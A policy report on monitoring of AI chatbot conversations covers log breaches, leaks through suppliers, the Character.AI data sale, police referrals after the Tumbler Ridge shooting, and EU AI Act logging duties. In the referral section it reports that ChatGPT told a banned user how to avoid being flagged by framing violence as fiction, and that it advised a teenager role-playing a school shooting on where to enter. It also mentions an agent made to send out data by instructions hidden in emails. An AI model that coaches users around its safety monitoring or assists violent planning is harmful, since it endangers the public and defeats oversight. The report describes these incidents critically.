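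Investigating coordinated misuse requires both aggregate and account-level data. Staff noticed the accounts that were generating search keywords through Clio's groups, but had to examine the accounts themselves before they could justify a ban. Aggregate data can help a company decide where to look, but it would be unfair to punish everyone in a group based on the group's description.

Investigators need the individual records to explain a single incident, but Clio discards most of their detail in its first step. A description of ten thousand refunds would be the same whether Maria Lopez's $45 went to her or to the other customer named Lopez.

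## How does monitoring expose the people it records?

A company that keeps individual conversations for its investigations can also lose them to a thief, publish them by accident or pass them to a new owner.

### Why AI logs reveal so much

People usually type only a few words into a web search, but when they ask a chatbot for help they tend to explain their situation, answer follow-up questions and come back the next day. Chat & Ask AI, an app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million, stored a file for each user with their complete chat history, the time of each chat and the name they had given the chatbot. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, users had asked the app to write suicide notes and to explain how to make methamphetamine. A stranger who opens such a file can see what else the user asked and when, but can't tell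 whether a question came from despair, curiosity or work on a novel.

Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes data stored by 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to many companies' models. The data included what looked like private documents that users had uploaded for a model to analyse. Some of the chats also contained birth dates and home addresses that users had apparently typed in themselves.

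An agent's trace can also hold text that the user never typed, such as every email the agent opened. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes an exposed database in which a property management company had stored AI-written summaries of its internal emails, with sensitive information about tenants and owners.

### Logs left open on the internet

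In January 2025, just after the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, the security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's computers anyone could reach from the internet. Within minutes it found a database that required no password and accepted queries from an ordinary browser. One table held more than a million log entries, including chats in plain text and secret keys to other systems. Wiz stopped after listing what was there and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

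Two exposures in 2026 were larger, at least in volume.

| Service | Date | Data left open | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Found January 2025 | Over 1 million log entries | Unknown |
| Chat & Ask AI | Reported January 2026 | 300 million messages | Over 25 million |
| 302.ai | Found August 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown |

The figures for Chat & Ask AI come from an independent researcher who analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in an incident database, gives 406 million records from more than 18 million people. A record isn't necessarily a message, which may explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain the smaller number of people.

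Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the exposed 302.ai files. But the files stayed open for about a month after the discovery, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, and nobody outside the company knows how long they had been open before that. The operator would need a log of who opened the files to rule out theft.

The faults were ordinary. Chat & Ask AI had misconfigured Firebase, a Google platform for building apps, so that almost anyone could become an "authenticated" user and read the app's storage. The software apparently checked whether users had logged in but not whether the records belonged to them. The app passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but keeps its own copy, which those providers' retention limits don't cover.

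Shorter retention limits what such a mistake can expose. If the kitchen-appliance shop stores 2,000 conversations a day, a 30-day limit leaves 60,000 at risk at any moment and a seven-day limit leaves 14,000. But the seven-day limit again loses evidence, because the shop would no longer have the conversation if a customer complained after a week. In DeepSeek's case, a 30-day limit would have made no difference, because the entries went back only to 6 January.

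Encryption would have helped there, but only if DeepSeek had encrypted the text before writing it to the database and kept the key somewhere else. Encrypting the disk is not enough when anyone can query the database. Encrypting the text also stops an investigator from directly searching it for every conversation in which the chatbot promised sixty days. Somebody has to decrypt all of it first or keep a searchable index, which itself reveals information about the text.

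A company can also store names and accounts in one database and conversations in another, linked only by a code. A thief then needs both databases to connect a conversation to a person, while an investigator has to do little more than request access a second time. Separating the databases does not protect users who type identifying details into the chat, as some 302.ai users did with their own addresses.

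### Suppliers and middlemen

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel became aware that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data could include a person's name, email address, approximate location, browser and account identifiers. It contained no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI notified the people affected but did not say publicly how many there were. In December it clarified that they included some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to its help centre.

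This data was telemetry, the least personal part of a log, but a criminal can still use it. An email that addresses a programmer by name and mentions her company's OpenAI account is more convincing than ordinary spam, and OpenAI warned its customers about such messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It could also have sent Mixpanel a random code for each visitor and kept the list of names itself, which is one of the least burdensome protections in this area. The analysts could still have counted visits, and an investigator who needed a name would have had to ask OpenAI to look it up.

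The content of conversations also passes through suppliers. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, tested where it goes. His team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained bait, such as a working but worthless key to an Amazon cloud account or a web link that existed nowhere else. The team sent each piece of bait in only one request to one provider, so any later use of it showed which route had leaked.

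Attackers used the bait planted in prompts to at least three companies that host models. They stole a few hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords*. Some of the keys came from prompts that the host had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the attackers copied prompts as they entered the host's systems, in which case encrypting the stored logs would not have stopped them. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the attackers probably have those too.

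Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some businesses reach a model through a marketplace that passes each request to one of several resellers, who could read and keep the prompts with standard logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the bait links in more than half the requests sent to its models between July and October. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the share was about two-thirds for requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention.

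A program may open a link without anyone reading or storing the prompt. But somebody opened some of the links months after the single request that contained them, so at least those prompts, or the links in them, had been stored. One link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. The test is strong evidence that a retention setting can fail somewhere along a chain of resellers, but not that large providers break the agreements they sign directly with customers. Moore recommends that a business that can't run a model on its own machines go directly to a large provider.

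### Private conversations in search results

Several chatbots let users turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. In 2025 these pages began to appear in search engines. One researcher collected around 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and about 600 Claude conversations also appeared in search results, according to ETV Bharat's *Hundreds Of Personal Claude Chats Surfaced On Google Search Exposing Sensitive Information* (2026). xAI's chatbot Grok had the same problem.

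More shared Claude chats were exposed in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports at least 200 conversations, which included health records, keys to cryptocurrency wallets and children's phone numbers. The number of people affected is unknown because one user may have shared several chats, and the chats mention other people.

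Anthropic and Google blamed different people for shared Claude chats appearing in search results. Anthropic said a link becomes discoverable only after somebody posts it publicly, and Google replied that the owner of a website decides what search engines may list (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). Both accounts can be true. The user chose to create a public page, but Anthropic described it as viewable by anyone with the link, which is narrower than a page that strangers can find by searching.

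Anthropic had used a robots.txt file, which asks search engines not to fetch certain pages, but a search engine that finds a link to such a page elsewhere can still list its address. A "noindex" tag on the page tells search engines not to list it. OKDIARIO's *Hundreds of private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI* reports that the pages WIRED inspected had no such tag. The tag would not have stopped someone who already had the link from opening the page. Preventing that requires a login, as with shared chats on Claude's business plans, which only members of the same organisation can open.

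These protections make sharing less convenient. They don't reduce what an investigator can obtain, because the provider still has its own copy of the conversation. The results had disappeared from Google by 27 July, but anyone who had already copied a page could keep it.

### When the records change owner

Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put nearly all its assets up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address. Users had discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors.

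The sale also covered the risk scores that Character.AI's monitoring had given to users it flagged. If the buyer receives these scores, people whom the software flagged by mistake will be under suspicion at a company they have never dealt with, but if it doesn't, users flagged for good reason will have a clean record there.

In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed deal. The company's privacy policy had promised that it did "not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) points out that the policy also allowed the company to disclose data in a business transfer such as a sale of assets, which made the promise weaker than it sounded. The attorneys general had a better argument under a federal statute that requires bankrupt companies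 to manage their property according to state law, because several states restrict the sale of sensitive data.

The state attorneys general also objected to the buyer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the proposed contract did not name the buyer's owners. The contract did not require the buyer to honour the old privacy policy or users' deletion requests. It also did not prohibit the buyer from reselling the data, according to the court filing quoted in Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*.

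Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data moves with the platform, so people keep their accounts and chats. The transfer excludes the accounts of under-18s and the data associated with them. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says the new owner is committed to its privacy standards. A hearing on whether to approve the deal is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

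The terms meet one of the states' demands, but the transfer still includes adults' conversations about illness and self-harm. The exclusion for users under 18 can work only when Character.AI knows their age, so a fifteen-year-old who gave a false age may well be treated as an adult.

A stricter rule would require a platform to delete every conversation when it is sold, unless the user agreed to the transfer. Creditors would lose money, because the platform would be worth less without its users' histories. Character.AI also faces state investigations and lawsuits over claims that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Deleting the children's chats could destroy the evidence in those cases, which could be a greater loss than the creditors'. A court could avoid this by having an independent custodian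 hold a sealed copy for those cases alone, but someone would have to guard it and pay for it.

### People who never agreed to be recorded

Users at least had the chance to read a privacy policy, unlike the tenants in the property company's emails and the children whose phone numbers appeared in shared Claude chats. The 302.ai files included conversations from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The customers had written to the manufacturer and may never have heard of the service that exposed their messages.

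Bystanders can't do much afterwards either. Ruth, the bus driver in Leeds whose daughter asked Claude for help with a letter, can't change a setting in her daughter's account. If she asked the provider to delete whatever it held about her Parkinson's disease, the provider would have to search other people's conversations for someone matching her description, and so read more private chats. Excluding under-18s' accounts from the Character.AI sale leaves a similar gap, because a father's conversation about his daughter's eating disorder is in an adult's account.

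Storing less about bystanders helps protect them. The shop could have software replace third parties' names and addresses before a trace reaches storage, or delete the emails an agent has read after a few days and keep only a list of its actions. Either would hamper an investigation of an attack like EchoLeak. With only the list of actions, investigators could see that the agent had sent out private data, but not the emailed instructions that made it do so. A compromise is to delete the emails early unless a classifier has flagged the task, which protects most bystanders but loses the evidence of any attack the classifier missed.

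### Employees

A company has good reasons to log how its employees use AI, for example to find out whether anyone pasted customers' data into a chatbot. But a log detailed enough to show this can also show a manager that an employee asked how to word a complaint about him, or what her rights are during a long illness.

Some employees respond by using a personal account instead, according to workshops held by Rao and colleagues, though a workshop can't establish how common this is. The employer then loses its record of the work, and the work may become less safe because personal accounts lack protections that business accounts have. The shared Claude chats in search results included details of a corporate project and what appeared to be proprietary healthcare research. Links shared from Claude's business plans would have opened only for colleagues, though nobody has shown that the people who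 wrote these chats were avoiding an employer's logs.

An employer could reduce the incentive by storing the text of conversations unread and opening it only after an alert, with a record of who opened it and why. Staff would still have to trust the company to follow this rule, and the security team could no longer browse the logs for problems that no alert covers.

### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

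People may decide not to ask a question if they expect a stranger, an employer or the police to read it. Good evidence on chatbot users is scarce, and the case for such an effect rests mainly on earlier research into web searches and reading. That research compared people's behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how closely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found a fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

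Both studies measured what people did, which is better evidence than asking them whether they felt watched. But everyone heard about Snowden's revelations at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and other events that summer may have influenced the figures. It is also unclear how well the results apply to chatbots. The revelations concerned government surveillance, whereas a chatbot user may think mainly of the company seeing their messages, if they think of anyone. A chatbot's friendly tone may also make people forget that a record exists.

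The leaked conversations show that many people confide in chatbots anyway. They can't show how many others held back, because logs don't include questions that people decided not to type. A provider could find out more by prominently telling a random half of its users that staff may read flagged chats, and comparing how often each half asks about illness or suicide. The comparison would need only the totals for each half.

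If fear of exposure does stop people from writing about sensitive subjects, some lose help they needed, and the provider's figures become harder to interpret. A fall in flagged conversations about suicide after a well-publicised leak could mean that fewer users were in danger, or that just as many were in danger but fewer wrote about it.

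## When should a company report a user to the police?

Reviewers at an AI company sometimes read a flagged conversation that looks like preparation for an attack. The company can then make a *referral*, which means giving the police information about a user without a warrant or other request. In June 2025 OpenAI considered a referral for the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, and decided against it. About eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

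### The Tumbler Ridge case

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canada's culture minister, Owen and Hayes (2026) recount that OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations several times that June. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police. The company decided the material did not meet its threshold, closed the account and did not contact the police.

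Van Rootselaar then used a second account. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had told her how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. News reports of nine deaths include her own. Global News reported 27 people injured.

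OpenAI confirmed the earlier ban that month. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in California, and British Columbia followed on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the province's claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, and it wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where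 damages would probably be much smaller.

### What OpenAI accepts and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI accepts that its systems flagged the account and that it banned the account for violent content but did not refer it to the police. It says the material did not reach the threshold of an "imminent and credible risk", according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). It also accepts that Van Rootselaar returned using a second account. It has said it would have reported the first account under guidelines it adopted later, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

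In its lawsuit, the province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police and that the company's leaders did not act on the advice, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They also claim that OpenAI tells users whose accounts it closes for dangerous behaviour how to come back. The province also alleges that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, could have prevented the attack.

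The allegation about the staff has some support outside the lawsuits. According to a summary in Mint, an Indian newspaper, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that employees thought Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence might signal a real attack and argued for a referral. But the province's complaint relies partly on the Journal's reporting, along with whistleblowers, so the two accounts aren't independent.

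It's much harder to establish that a call would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find the person behind the account, take the messages seriously and have legal grounds to act, for example by seizing weapons. Any action they took in June would also have had to remain effective until February.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge the conversations. British Columbia asked to see them and OpenAI refused. In September the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs in the California cases secret, except for details such as instructions for making weapons. The parties must file the less redacted documents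 on 8 December.

### The "imminent and credible" test

A risk is credible if there is good reason to think the user may act on it, and imminent if the attack may come soon. OpenAI said it saw no evidence of an imminent attack in June 2025, and in the narrow sense it may have been right, because no attack came for more than seven months. The staff may therefore have applied the test correctly, in which case the test was the problem, although Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the decision not to report the user "an egregious human error". Someone who is slowly working up to a shooting months away is dangerous but not an imminent threat. The unsealed conversations could change this reading if they mention a date.

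In April 2026 OpenAI kept the phrase "imminent and credible" but described its criteria as flexible. A user may now meet the criteria for a police report without explicitly discussing the target, means and timing of the violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help the company assess difficult cases.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to work out criteria for referring users to the police, using about ten cases. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT after school to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. The Texas teenager uploaded photos of himself with a gun, a map of his school and pictures of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised him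 on where to enter the building.

The Texas conversations included a target and a weapon but apparently no date, and the boy called them fantasies. If OpenAI had required a stated time, it could have dismissed the case just because there wasn't one. Under the April criteria, it would have to decide whether the fantasy was a plan. OpenAI's employees know of no violence by him since.

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

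At the time of that meeting, OpenAI referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it referred over 200, an annual rate of more than 800, which is at least 27 times the earlier rate. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, but better detection or more users would also raise the count.

The total number of referrals can't show whether the new threshold is better than the old one. Suppose 40 of the accounts reviewed in a quarter belong to people who are preparing an attack, and OpenAI publishes a total of 200 referrals. If the referrals include 38 of those people, the company has reported 162 harmless users and missed two dangerous ones. If they include only four, it has reported 196 harmless users and missed 36 dangerous ones.

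Knowing what happened after each referral would help, but only to a limited extent. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have meant to attack anyone. If OpenAI had reported the Texas teenager, the quiet months that followed would have made the referral look successful.

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and Rijo notes that it links to two news reports as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. If those dates are right, he was in custody from about 20 June, so his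 referral came before the third quarter and isn't among that quarter's 200.

The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without those replies, an investigator can't tell whether the chatbot discouraged the plan, suggested it or treated it as a story.

OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. The company has promised an update every six months but has not said which figures it will publish. Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. OpenAI also has not promised to say how many referrals the police found to be justified.

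### The case for more reports and the case for fewer

OpenAI's investigators argued at the 2025 meeting for far more referrals. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, makes the same case, arguing that the deaths were preventable. OpenAI's legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's private views, wanted to give users more privacy. The company also noted that police can distress a young person and their family by turning up unannounced.

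Part of this disagreement can be written as an inequality. A referral does more good than harm on average if

p · q · H > (1 − p) · C

Here p is the probability that the user would otherwise attack, q is the probability that a report would prevent the attack, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the harm of reporting a harmless person. In the earlier invented example, one in 22 of the users left after two rounds of automatic checks was dangerous. If reporting prevents three in ten attacks, reporting everyone in that group is worthwhile only if an attack is more than 70 times as bad as a wrongful report. If one in a thousand is dangerous, an attack must be over 3,300 times as bad.

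Many people would accept 70 upsetting visits to prevent one school shooting. But the company does not control C, which may be a short conversation on a doorstep or, if the Brazilian farmer is innocent, 54 days in custody. OpenAI operates worldwide, and a threshold that makes sense where the police send a trained social worker could do serious damage where they send an armed unit.

The inequality also leaves out people who would never be referred to the police. A teenager frightened by his own violent thoughts may not tell a chatbot about them if he expects the police to read the message, and then nobody can direct him to help. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects more broadly in *Everything All At Once* (2026) that mandatory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. In an earlier article, Geist (2026) recalled that critics of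 a 2021 Canadian proposal had warned that such a duty would make companies report too much.

Users may still worry about being reported even though there were only 200 referrals among hundreds of millions of users, because people don't tend to judge this risk from statistics. Another worry is that people who know about the policy will disguise their plans as fiction, as Van Rootselaar reportedly learned to do, so the police will hear mostly about people who are candid or distressed. This can only be partly true, since the Tennessee student and the Brazilian farmer apparently made little effort to hide what they were writing.

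Some measures fall between doing nothing and calling the police. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). For a teenager who poses no threat, an alert is much less harmful than a police visit. It can't help if the accounts aren't linked, and a parent has no power to investigate a stranger's threat against a school.

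### A therapist's duty to warn

American law has a model for a duty to report a threat made in confidence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

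California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

OpenAI's position in June 2025 resembled a therapist's, because trained people had read a user's private account of violence and judged how dangerous she was. But a therapist has met the patient, usually knows his history and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer has only a stranger's text. The resemblance also gives the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs only limited help. The first account's conversations reportedly named a famous mall as a target, and a mall is not an identifiable person whom anyone could warn. In the original case, the psychologist did call the police, but Tarasoff was still killed.

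### How monitoring creates liability

A negligence plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm. A company that monitors its users produces evidence that it could have. British Columbia calls the harm in Tumbler Ridge "not just foreseeable but known" because OpenAI flagged the account and staff discussed it. A company that didn't monitor its users would have no flag, discussion or ban for a lawyer to cite. Past reports to police can also add to a company's legal risk. If the Texas teenager had attacked his school, his victims' lawyers would have asked why OpenAI reported the student in Tennessee and not him.

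This gives companies a reason to monitor users less, but doing so is not a complete defence, because a court could decide that a careful company would have checked. British Columbia's claim that ChatGPT is a defective product also concerns how the chatbot behaved, and such a claim needn't depend on what OpenAI's employees had read.

A company that reports too readily runs a different legal risk. Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, generally requires consent before a business discloses personal information. It has exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life and for evidence that a person is about to break the law, but a reviewer's unease about a violent short story may fit neither. A company that uses the emergency exception must also inform the user of the disclosure in writing without delay. Canadian regulators have shown they will act against OpenAI, at least over training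 data. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that four privacy commissioners found that the company had broken the law when it developed its early models.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers may disclose the content of their users' communications, with an exception for emergencies. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. However, she was deciding whether to seal court records, not whether reporting a user to the police would be lawful.

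Because of these exceptions, privacy law should rarely deter a company from reporting an obvious emergency. It matters more in doubtful cases, where the company could face a lawsuit whether or not it reports. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting companies from liability when they make a reasonable decision in good faith, as California does for therapists who give a warning. If the law protected only the decision to report, though, companies would have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases to the police.

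### Duties in Canada, the United States and the European Union

Canada and the United States both require companies to report one kind of crime, offences involving child sexual abuse material. Since 2011, providers of internet services in Canada have had to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone used their service for such an offence. Osler's *Bill C-16* (2025) explains that many people read this law as covering only a narrow group of internet providers, and the bill would clarify that it includes online platforms. US federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house but does not require them to search for it.

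OpenAI makes hundreds of thousands of such reports, but the practice is a poor guide to handling threats of violence. Hash matching detects illegal images by comparing them with a list of known ones, and no similar list exists of sentences written only by people who go on to kill.

| Law | Must a company report a threat to someone's life? | Must it look for threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, current law | No general duty | No |
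| Canada, Bill C-34 | No, but it must publish its criteria and number of reports | In practice yes, for chatbots |
| United States, federal law | No general duty | No |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Yes, if a hosting service becomes aware of it | No general duty |

The European rule is the strictest of these on reporting. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than an imminent and credible risk, and the crime need only be likely. It is less certain that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and the transparency report OpenAI publishes under the Act doesn't settle the question for every part of ChatGPT. The Act also bars governments from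 imposing a general duty to monitor, so here too a company that monitors conversations may have to report more than one that doesn't.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Despite pressure after Tumbler Ridge, the bill would not require companies to report users to the police. Companies would instead have to publish any criteria they use to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious bodily harm. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the provision for one category of online services. Those services would also have to publish the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The provision doesn't require them to publish how many cases they considered and rejected, or what the police found, although the government could add such requirements by regulation.

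Chatbots would also have to respond when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available. This offers the user help without telling the police. But a company's software has to check every conversation to find the ones it should interrupt, an objection raised in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. OpenAI already checks ChatGPT conversations in this way, so the duty would change more for companies that don't. Users could still avoid the interruption by presenting their plans as fiction, because they wouldn't be expressing an intention.

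The bill sets penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). It also provides for a later review, at five years according to Geist, to recommend whether companies should have to notify the police after all.

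By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments to the bill in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Officials had estimated in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that schedule, Canada would have no working regulator to receive the companies' figures until about the end of 2028.

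## Which incidents must be logged and reported, and to whom?

Besides referring a user to the police over what the user might do, a company may have to tell a public authority what its own AI system has done. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require such reports, but they cover different companies and events. None would require anyone to report the kitchen-appliance shop's false promise of a sixty-day return period.

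### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking exams. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The shop's chatbot falls under neither. But if an employer buys a program from a software firm to rank job applicants, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer.

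Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a CV-ranking program to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the program may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the employer. The Act prescribes particular entries only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of a CV-ranking program must decide for itself which events to log, which is why the unfinished technical standards matter.

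Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a hiring program to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the employer using it. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Neither can rely on the company whose AI model the program uses, because that company may delete its own copy after 30 days. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant, because she sees only her own rejection and it may take a year before anyone notices that the program gives lower scores to people like her.

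Article 72 requires the provider to draw up a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how the program performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
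- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other reportable incident. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could interfere with a later investigation of the cause. If the deployer discovers the incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

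If the program marked down every applicant who mentioned a disability, the firm would probably have fifteen days to report a breach of fundamental-rights law. The firm would have nothing to report if a tester caught the fault the evening before the program went live. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

### Which of these duties already apply

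The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that lawmakers hurried it through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

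| Article | Duty | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logging | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider keeps its logs for six months or more | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer keeps its logs for six months or more | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Provider's monitoring plan | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider's reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

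The later dates come from the amended *Article 113*, which postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the general starting date, which is 2 August 2026 according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

On paper, providers must already report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A software firm can therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems, and so nothing to report, until December 2027. That argument looks hard to rebut, and if it holds, the reporting duty does not yet apply to any system.

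Serious-incident reports normally go to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. The amendment also made an exception for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a chatbot running on its developer's own model. The EU's AI Office now solely supervises these systems and receives their reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Machinery moves out of the full high-risk regime, but the Commission must write equivalents of Articles 19, 72 and 73 into the machinery rules under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

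### Separate terms for general-purpose models

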